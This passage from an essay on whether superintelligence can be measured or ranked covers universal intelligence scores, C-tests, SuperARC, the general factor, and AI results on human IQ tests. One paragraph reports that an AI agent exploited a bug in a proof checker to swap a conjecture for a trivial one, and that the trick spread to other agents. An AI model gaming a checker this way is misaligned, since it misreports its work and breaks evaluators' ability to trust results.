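Their machines are deliberately contrived, and a defender of the measure can ask for a natural one. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), considers accepting only machines that need a short translation program to and from some standard machine, but objects that this only moves the problem to choosing the standard. Two sensible testers using ordinary programming languages would probably still agree that a person is more intelligent than Deep Blue, but they might disagree about two superintelligences with different strengths. The test's human author no longer has to know any answers, but can still influence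 who ranks first by choosing the machine.

### Whether simple environments leave any room at the top

The formula gives most weight to simple environments, which very able minds might all master. If two agents do equally well everywhere except in one environment of 40 bits, their scores differ by at most $2^{-40}$, about one part in a trillion. That is enough to rank them in theory, but a tester who drew environments at random by weight would pick that one only about once in a trillion draws.

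This example exaggerates the problem. Each extra bit halves the weight of an environment but can nearly double the number of environments, so complex ones matter far more as a group than individually. To pick a figure for illustration, suppose that all the environments of exactly $n$ bits together have a share of

$$\frac{1}{n(n+1)}$$

of the total weight. Those above 99 bits then have 1 percent, and those above 999 bits have 0.1 percent. Two agents that were perfect up to 99 bits could still do differently in one sampled environment out of a hundred, and a test with a few thousand environments could detect this.

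Complexity also differs from difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an extremely complex environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. A short program can generate extremely hard tasks, such as factoring large numbers, because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count how long a program runs. The weighting therefore leaves some room to distinguish between very able minds. But a tester who draws environments at random doesn't know how many are hard for such minds, and they would probably tie on most of the sample.

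### C-tests

The AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo had found a more practical measure of complexity before Legg and Hutter published their definition. In 1998 he introduced the C-test, in which takers continue sequences of letters. A computer generates each sequence from a short program, so the tester knows the continuation in advance. The difficulty of a sequence $x$ is a quantity defined by the computer scientist Leonid Levin:

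$$Kt(x) = \min_p \left\{ \ell(p) + \log_2 \tau(p) \right\}$$

Here $p$ is any program that produces the sequence, $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits, and $\tau(p)$ is the number of steps it runs for. If the best program has 20 bits and takes 1,024 steps, the difficulty is 30 bits. A blind search through all programs that gives shorter ones more time would find it within about $2^{30}$ (a billion) steps. Each additional bit of difficulty doubles the work of such a search.

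A tester can calculate this quantity because it includes running time. A program that runs for ever has an infinite total, so the tester can stop waiting for it to finish.

C-tests also address the problem that a sequence can have several reasonable continuations. Hernández-Orallo accepted an item only if it was "unquestionable", meaning that all the shortest or nearly shortest programs that produce the sequence continue it the same way. The letters a, b, b, c, c fail this condition. The next letter is c if the rule is to write the first letter once, the second twice and the third three times, but d if the rule is to write a once and every later letter twice. The tester has to reject the item or show more letters.

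*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) reports that people solved fewer of the items with a high calculated difficulty, and that their results correlated with their scores on an IQ test. It calls these results preliminary, but they are encouraging because nobody had used human performance to set the difficulties. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) described the C-test as the only formal definition of intelligence that had so far led to a usable test, but repeated the criticism that it is static, because the taker looks at a sequence and answers, and never has to act or learn from the consequences.

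The tester also has to calculate an item's difficulty by searching through programs, which takes about as long as solving the item by blind search. A computer that can do $10^{18}$ steps can certify the difficulty of items up to about 60 bits. The tester can generate harder items but can't be sure how hard they are.

### A C-test for minds abler than the examiner

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, October 2026) presented a new version intended for machines more capable than their examiner. This version uses a language model as the reference machine, so a "program" is a description in English. For example, "the first letter of the chemical symbol of each atomic element" produces H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N. The length of a description in bits depends on how improbable its words are according to the model. A word with a probability of 1 in 8 adds 3 bits.

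An inexpensive model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote 151 descriptions and turned them into sequences. For 107 of them, repeated attempts gave a consistent sequence. The same model then looked for rival descriptions that were about as simple but gave a different continuation. Showing more terms eliminated the rivals for 71 sequences. A small model, Qwen3-14B, then received the visible terms with a hint, such as "chemical elements", and had to produce the continuation. It succeeded on 51, which became the certified items. An item's difficulty is the complexity of the simplest successful hint plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the small model needed.

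The small model can certify items that far stronger systems fail, because it only has to follow the hint, which is much easier than discovering the rule.

Twelve AI systems took the test and had to give the next five terms. Item difficulty correlated with success at −0.79. For the ten systems that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, ability on the test correlated with the index at 0.76. According to the fitted curve, the success rate of the strongest system, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell below one third at 190 bits. The hardest certified item was at 380 bits, so the test has some harder items for more capable systems, though Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that there are few.

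The results depend on the reference machine here too. GPT-5.6 Sol's success falls below one third at 190 bits with Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 178 with Phi-4 and 283 with the smaller Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with all three, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was ahead of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with Qwen3-14B and behind it with the other two.

The examiner's limits also affect the items in two less obvious ways. If Gemini missed a shorter hint, the item is easier than its calculated difficulty. If it missed a rival description, the item has more than one good answer, and a taker who finds a better answer than the keyed one gets no marks. Such mistakes are most likely in complicated items, which are at the top of the scale. When every system fails a 350-bit item, the certificate shows that the keyed answer follows from the visible terms and the hint, but not that a brilliant taker would have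 chosen the same rule.

### SuperARC

In 2026, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues published a related test, *SuperARC*, in *Nature Communications*. They describe it as a test for superintelligence. Its premise is that understanding something means compressing it into a short rule that can also predict what comes next.

In the main test, an AI system sees a short sequence of zeros and ones and has to supply a formula that reproduces it. The researchers sort the correct answers into three kinds. A system may find a real rule, list the positions of the ones, or simply print the sequence. The score is

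$$\varphi = \delta_1 \rho_1 + \frac{\delta_2 \rho_2}{10} + \frac{\delta_3 \rho_3}{100}$$

where $\rho_1$, $\rho_2$ and $\rho_3$ are the shares of answers that are rules, lists of positions and copies. Each $\delta$ is a number from 0 to 1 for how well those answers compress the sequences.

| System | Real rules | Lists of positions | Copies | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTM/BDM (the researchers' own method) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
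| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| Gemini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models are far from superintelligence and that newer versions often do worse at this kind of reasoning, even as they improve on tests based on human tasks.

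The perfect score in the first row is weak evidence for that conclusion. CTM/BDM estimates complexity by running a huge number of small programs and recording which sequences they produce, then combining these results for longer sequences. The researchers also use it to measure how well an answer compresses a sequence, so they judge the method by its own standard. They write that it "would achieve" perfect scores and that it excels "by design". Their table lists it with AIXI, which nobody can run.

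The zeros are also hard to interpret. A system that only copied short sequences, which takes hardly any ability, would score about 0.007, higher than ChatGPT-5.2. The newer systems may have tried to find real rules and failed, or they may have answered in a form that the scoring did not accept. The score alone doesn't show whether either of these happened or the systems were unable to copy. Many short sequences also have no rule shorter than themselves, so printing the sequence is the best possible answer, yet a copy can never receive more than a hundredth of the marks.

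When the researchers drew repeated samples from the 100 binary sequences, the scores barely changed, which they take as evidence of robustness. This stability shows that the test is reliable, but it has no bearing on whether the test measures intelligence.

Hernández-Orallo criticises *SuperARC* for using a fixed stock of sequences and for not requiring that they be unquestionable. The second criticism applies mainly to a side experiment in which programs had to predict the last digit, because the main test accepts any formula that reproduces the given sequence. The language models did better on sequences of ordinary whole numbers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attributed this to memory and used only binary sequences for the main ranking, but Hernández-Orallo thinks a test should draw partly on shared human knowledge. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues concede that a system could excel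 at their test and still lack common sense, social intelligence or goal-directed behaviour.

### What Google DeepMind says is missing

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, see *SuperARC* as a possible way towards tests that do not saturate, but they don't think anyone has yet solved the problem of measuring superintelligence. In their report, they use Legg and Hutter's score to explain what greater intelligence means and say that this use is "not literal".

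The report defines a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Testing this directly would be hopelessly slow and require an enormous number of people. The report also suggests that we probably wouldn't recognise a superintelligence from mundane tasks alone.

Researchers can already measure superhuman performance on individual problems such as chess, but according to Genewein and colleagues, there is no finite and practical benchmark for *general* intelligence above the human level. Their report suggests investigating methods such as contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, compression tests, and AI systems that set problems for one another. It also mentions indirect measures such as economic productivity. The report calls measuring generality an unsolved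 problem and doesn't claim that any of these methods does it.

Automatic scoring is another difficulty, because a capable test-taker can look for mistakes in it instead of solving the task. The report describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly to other agents, though some objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. A contest has no answer key that could be wrong, but the programs that score contests and generated tasks can have similar bugs.

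The alternative is to set an open-ended goal, such as making scientific progress. According to the report, feedback on such goals is rare, so the evaluation would be slow and noisy. The report quotes a test proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: whether an AI system could come up with general relativity from what Einstein knew in the early 1900s. Human examiners could mark this test because they know the theory. But they would have to keep every later trace of the theory out of the system's training data, and success would show only that the system can match Einstein on that problem, not how far it can surpass him.

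## Whether there is one quantity to rank

The sceptical argument depends on the assumption that one mind can be more intelligent than another overall, not just better at particular tasks. This assumption works fairly well for people, because those who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. It may not work for minds built differently.

### What the general factor describes

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the general factor, *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores on a set of mental tests. Sets of tests that different psychologists built independently have produced general factors that correlate above 0.95 with one another.

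However, a general factor can appear without a general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests could produce one just by drawing on overlapping sets of abilities. Suppose a mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test draws on 50 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests then share about 25 abilities, and their scores correlate at about 0.5. A psychologist would find a strong general factor even though none of the 100 abilities is general.

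The factor also reflects only abilities in which people differ. Almost every adult can see that a drawing of a chair is missing a leg, so such an item does little to rank adults, and a test maker can leave it out. A machine may lack such an ability, and a high score on the remaining items would not reveal the gap.

Two skills can also correlate in people for reasons that don't apply to machines. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* describes a hypothetical "football quotient" with a written part and a physical part. Among people, the two scores would probably correlate, since those who play football tend to know its rules. A language model could get full marks on the written part without being able to kick a ball.

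### Whether the factor weakens at the top

Even among people, *g* may be less dominant at high levels of ability. Charles Spearman, who first described the factor in 1904, reported in 1927 that mental tests correlated at 0.78 on average among 22 children with low ability, but at only 0.47 among 78 ordinary children. Psychologists call this pattern Spearman's law of diminishing returns. In 1989, Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel found that correlations between mental tests were up to twice as high in low-IQ groups as in high-IQ groups.

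Other researchers have disputed the law. Gerard Fogarty and Lazar Stankov argued in 1995 that the result depends on how difficult the tests are for each group. In 2004, Peter Hartmann and Thomas Teasdale reported no support for the law in two large samples of Danish conscripts. A low ceiling can produce the same pattern by itself. If most of the able group get nearly full marks on a vocabulary test, their scores hardly vary and can't correlate strongly with their scores on other tests.

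If the law is real and holds at higher levels of intelligence, the abilities of minds far more intelligent than ours might be only loosely correlated, and a single number would describe them badly. But nobody has data on such minds, and a disputed trend among people is weak evidence about machines.

### When the same score means something different

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving an AI system a human test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

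Their main requirement is measurement invariance. A test has this property if takers with the same underlying ability have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols,

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\ k) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

where $X$ is the score, $\xi$ the ability, $y$ any level of it, $k$ the taker's group and $F$ the distribution of scores. Once we know how able a taker is, learning that it is a machine should not change our prediction of its score.

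This condition can fail for a machine trained on similar items. Suppose a person of average reasoning ability solves half the items in a 40-item test. A machine with the same reasoning ability was trained on 24 of the items and their answers. It gets all 24 right and half of the other 16, for a score of 32. If the items have a discrimination of 1.5, a person would need an IQ of about 114 to get that score. The test would rank the machine above a person with an IQ of 110, who reasons better than it does.

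Programmers could exploit human tests long before language models existed. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of ANALOGY, a program from the 1960s. A developer who knows what kind of puzzle a test uses can work out the general solution and write it into a program, so the score reflects the developer's intelligence more than the program's.

Memory is another difference. In a digit-span item, the examiner reads out a list of digits and the test taker repeats it. The longest list in the standard adult test has nine digits. A language model can get a perfect score by copying the list from its input, as a person could if allowed to read the digits from a sheet of paper.

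Nobody can observe ability directly, so researchers compare how the items behave in each group. A simple model of item $i$ is

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the item's baseline, $\lambda_i$ (the loading) is how strongly the answer depends on the ability, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. If a machine has memorised an item, the item's baseline is high for that machine and its loading is close to zero. A significant difference in these values between people and machines is evidence against invariance.

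Sühr and colleagues carried out such a comparison with a personality test. One item, meant to measure open-mindedness, asks takers whether they are inventive and find "clever ways to do things". Among 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so open-mindedness explained about 36 percent of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained only about 6 percent, and the item was related almost as strongly to neuroticism.

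This study illustrates the method well but is only indirect evidence about IQ tests, because it concerns personality and compares differences between people with differences between repeated runs of one model. GPT-4 also gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items, so the researchers had to leave those out.

### AI systems take human tests

In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale to six AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Clinical psychologists marked the answers and compared them with human norms. The models generally scored above the 98th percentile in verbal comprehension and working memory. In perceptual reasoning, which includes picture puzzles and incomplete drawings, five of the six scored below the 1st percentile.

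Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best perceptual score, 81, and a verbal score of 145. The average, 113, is far from both scores. If we assume for illustration that the two abilities correlate at 0.6, only about 1 person in a million has a verbal score at least 64 points higher than their perceptual score.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show what the best current systems can do. For newer models, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote their own test of 428 items, with lists of up to 1,600 digits or letters. The odds of a correct answer were more than 50 times as high for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as for Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the older model solved an item half the time, the newer model would solve it about 98 percent of the time.

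Progress was uneven, though. The models nearly mastered algebra puzzles about balanced scales written in words, but improved more slowly on similar puzzles in pictures. They made little progress at noticing what was missing from an image. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspect a limit in the models' design, but also mention that the models may have had too little visual training data, which would be easier to fix.

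The vocabulary items show that a question can be hard for people but easy for a language model. The researchers used increasingly rare words to make the items harder, but the models did about as well on rare words as on common ones. Knowing many rare words usually shows that a person has read a great deal and learned well from it. It is weaker evidence about a language model, which was trained on far more text than a person could read.

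In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave ten AI models three tests from clinical psychology. In one, the taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and loses marks for opening a box that cannot contain one. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had that record, but GPT-5 scored only 0.63 in one version with pictures, and 0.99 once the researchers added a description in words. A score of 0.63 would suggest a poor memory in a person, but in GPT-5 it reflected difficulty using what it saw.

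The way test takers answered also mattered. The researchers gave the models a text version of Raven's matrices, a classic IQ test that involves completing patterns.

| Model | Choosing from eight answers | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |

GPT-5 ranks last of these three in one format and first in the other. With 200 items, its 5-point lead over Grok in the second format could be chance, but its 15-point deficit in the first probably isn't. The comparison is also imperfect because Grok and Claude ran without extended reasoning. Even so, an examiner who used only one format could not have seen that the ranking depended on the format.

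AI systems have also reached the top of human tests other than IQ tests. On the Law School Admission Test, which measures logical reasoning and has a maximum score of 180, GPT-3.5 scored 149 and GPT-4 scored 163. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a score of 180. A lawyer who did that well would be unlikely to invent court cases, but Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom an American judge sanctioned for citing fake cases that an AI had generated. That AI was not the one with the perfect score, but the incident shows why we can't simply apply evidence about human test-takers to machines. Bostrom had the same kind of doubt about an AI with an IQ of 6,455.

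### Tests made for AI

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests to attribute human traits to AI and should instead build tests for AI from scratch. They would first find out how AI systems differ from one another, then define traits that describe those differences, some of which might have human counterparts. Testers would also have an advantage over psychologists, because they can change a model's training data or reorder the answer options and measure the effect on the score.

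The paper acknowledges a problem with this plan. A psychologist can draw a representative sample of a country's adults, but nobody knows what a representative sample of AI models would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals. New models also appear so quickly that the population may have changed by the time a test is ready.

Sühr and colleagues object to calling a benchmark score a measurement of intelligence, but not to using benchmarks as competitions. They accept evidence that models often rank in the same order on a fresh set of similar questions, at least when the models learned from the same data. That order may be enough for someone who only wants to know which of two similar systems does better on a certain kind of task.

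### A general factor across AI models

Several researchers have looked for a general factor among AI models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Krakauer compares his result with one that Ilić and Gignac published in 2024.

| Study | AI models | Benchmarks | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis | General factor explains about 66% of variation |
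| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal component analysis | First component explains 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One general factor |

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. Confirmatory factor analysis tests how well a proposed structure, such as one general ability and several narrower ones, fits the scores. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found that a single factor fitted its benchmarks, though it didn't fully explain the correlations between some pairs. For example, models that did better than expected on a common-sense benchmark tended to do worse on one that tests for popular misconceptions.

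An AI model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, and this pattern is apparently even more reliable than it is in people. The reason may simply be that developers keep making models larger and training them on more data, which improves scores across benchmarks. Similarly, among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size.

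Krakauer tested part of this explanation by removing the trend over time, comparing each model with what would be expected for its release date. The first component still explained 77 percent. Newer models being better at everything therefore does not fully explain the result, but models released in the same month can also differ greatly in size.

Krakauer also divided the models by period, using four benchmarks. The first component explained 92 percent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64 percent among four models from late 2024 onwards. He thinks this suggests that AI models are becoming more specialised, but concedes that four models are too few to confirm it. Saturation may also contribute to the drop. When the best models all score near the maximum, their scores correlate weakly, for the same reason that able people's scores do on an easy test.

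A very strong factor among AI models would help predict a new model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others, if developers built that model much as they built earlier ones, but it would not put the models on a human scale. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) states that its Capabilities Index reflects how difficult tasks are for AI systems, not for people.

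### Strange intelligence

Arguably, AI has no IQ at all. People once regarded chess and formal logic as the height of human thought, yet machines mastered chess long before they could hold a conversation. Later, chatbots wrote fluent essays but miscounted the letters in a word. If AI had something like an IQ, we should be able to predict what a system can do from its score, and surprises like these should be rare. Modern systems also rely on search engines, code and other tools, so it isn't always clear whether the IQ would belong to the model alone or to the model with its tools.

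The studies above count against the strongest version of this view, which denies that different AI skills are correlated. But the surprises remain, because two AI models can differ from each other consistently while both do easily what people find hard.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) contrasts "familiar" intelligence, which has the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, with "strange intelligence", which may be superhuman in one field and worse than a person in another. Even within a field, a strange intelligence may combine a brilliant insight with a mistake few people would make.

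On this view, a silly error does not by itself show that a system lacks great general intelligence, just as our inability to sense electric fields in water does not show that we lack it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that general intelligence, the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, comes in degrees, but they deny that it can be reduced to one number without arbitrary choices. For any formula that combines scores on different tasks, another is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

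According to Sühr and colleagues, the benchmark MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Suppose model A gets 90 percent right in law and 50 percent in chemistry, and model B gets 80 percent in law and 90 percent in chemistry. If every question counts equally, A wins by 84 percent to 81. If the two subjects count equally, B wins by 85 percent to 70. There is no obvious reason why intelligence should depend more on law than on chemistry.

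The argument from weights is convincing when each taker is better at a different subject, as here. It is weaker when one taker is better at both, because no choice of weights can then rank the other first.

### Mathematics or software

Ranking two leading AI models raises the same difficulty. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Astra also set a record of 170 on a version of the index based only on mathematics, but on the software engineering version, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164. A mathematician and a programmer choosing the better model for their own work would therefore choose different ones.

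An overall ranking therefore depends on how much weight each field gets. Suppose, for illustration, that Fable 5.1 scores 165 in mathematics. Astra then has the higher average across the two fields if mathematics gets more than 37.5 percent of the weight, and Fable 5.1 does if mathematics gets less.

The gaps are small enough to leave some doubt. Epoch AI gave the earlier GPT-5.5 Pro an overall score of 161.7, with an interval from about 159 to 165, so a lead of two or three points may not be real. Other testers reach different results. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra and Fable 5.1 were tied on both its general index and its index of coding agents, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". OpenAI has an obvious interest in that claim, but software engineering is also broad enough for different systems to lead on different benchmarks.

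### Ranking by dominance

Someone who believes minds can be ranked can compare them without weighting the tasks. One mind dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The table gives invented scores out of 10 for four minds.

| Mind | Proofs | Strategy | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Q | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| R | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| S | 3 | 4 | 2 |

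Dominance ranks four of the six pairs, since P dominates Q, and P, Q and R each dominate S. These rankings need no common unit. P would still dominate Q if someone squared all the strategy scores or took their logarithms. Dominance doesn't rank R against P or Q. R is better than P at strategy but worse at the rest, and Q is better than R at languages but worse at strategy.

A superintelligence that was better than every human at every task on a long and varied list would deserve to rank above us, whatever the tasks had in common. This is a good reply to the claim that minds can never be ranked without weighting tasks arbitrarily. It is less helpful for ranking two superintelligences, because each might be better at some of the tasks.

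Small errors can also create or destroy dominance. Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both scored 87.8 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to an OpenAI table reproduced by Vellum, an AI software company. Vellum also reports that the older model scored 68.1 on Artificial Analysis's coding index and the newer one 67.2. Fable 5 therefore dominates its successor on these two tests, but only because of a 0.9-point difference, which is weak evidence of a real advantage. Vellum calls the scores effectively tied.

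Longer lists of tasks make dominance rarer. If the abler of two minds has a 90 percent chance of winning each task, independently of the others, it wins all of 20 tasks only 12 percent of the time, and all of 100 tasks about once in 38,000 lists. Strange intelligence makes dominance rarer still. An AI that proves new theorems but fails to notice that a chair is missing a leg does not dominate a six-year-old who notices.

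One mind cannot dominate another on every conceivable task if the two ever act differently, because a test author could always add a task that rewards only what the weaker mind would do. Ranking minds by dominance therefore still requires someone to choose the tasks and exclude such contrived ones, even though it avoids having to choose how to weight them.

Ranking one mind above another whenever it wins on most tasks can produce a circle. Suppose A scores 3, 1 and 2 on three tasks, B scores 2, 3 and 1, and C scores 1, 2 and 3. A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Requiring a win on at least 95 tasks out of 100 prevents such circles among fewer than 20 minds, but it leaves more pairs unranked, and the test's author still has to choose the 100 tasks.
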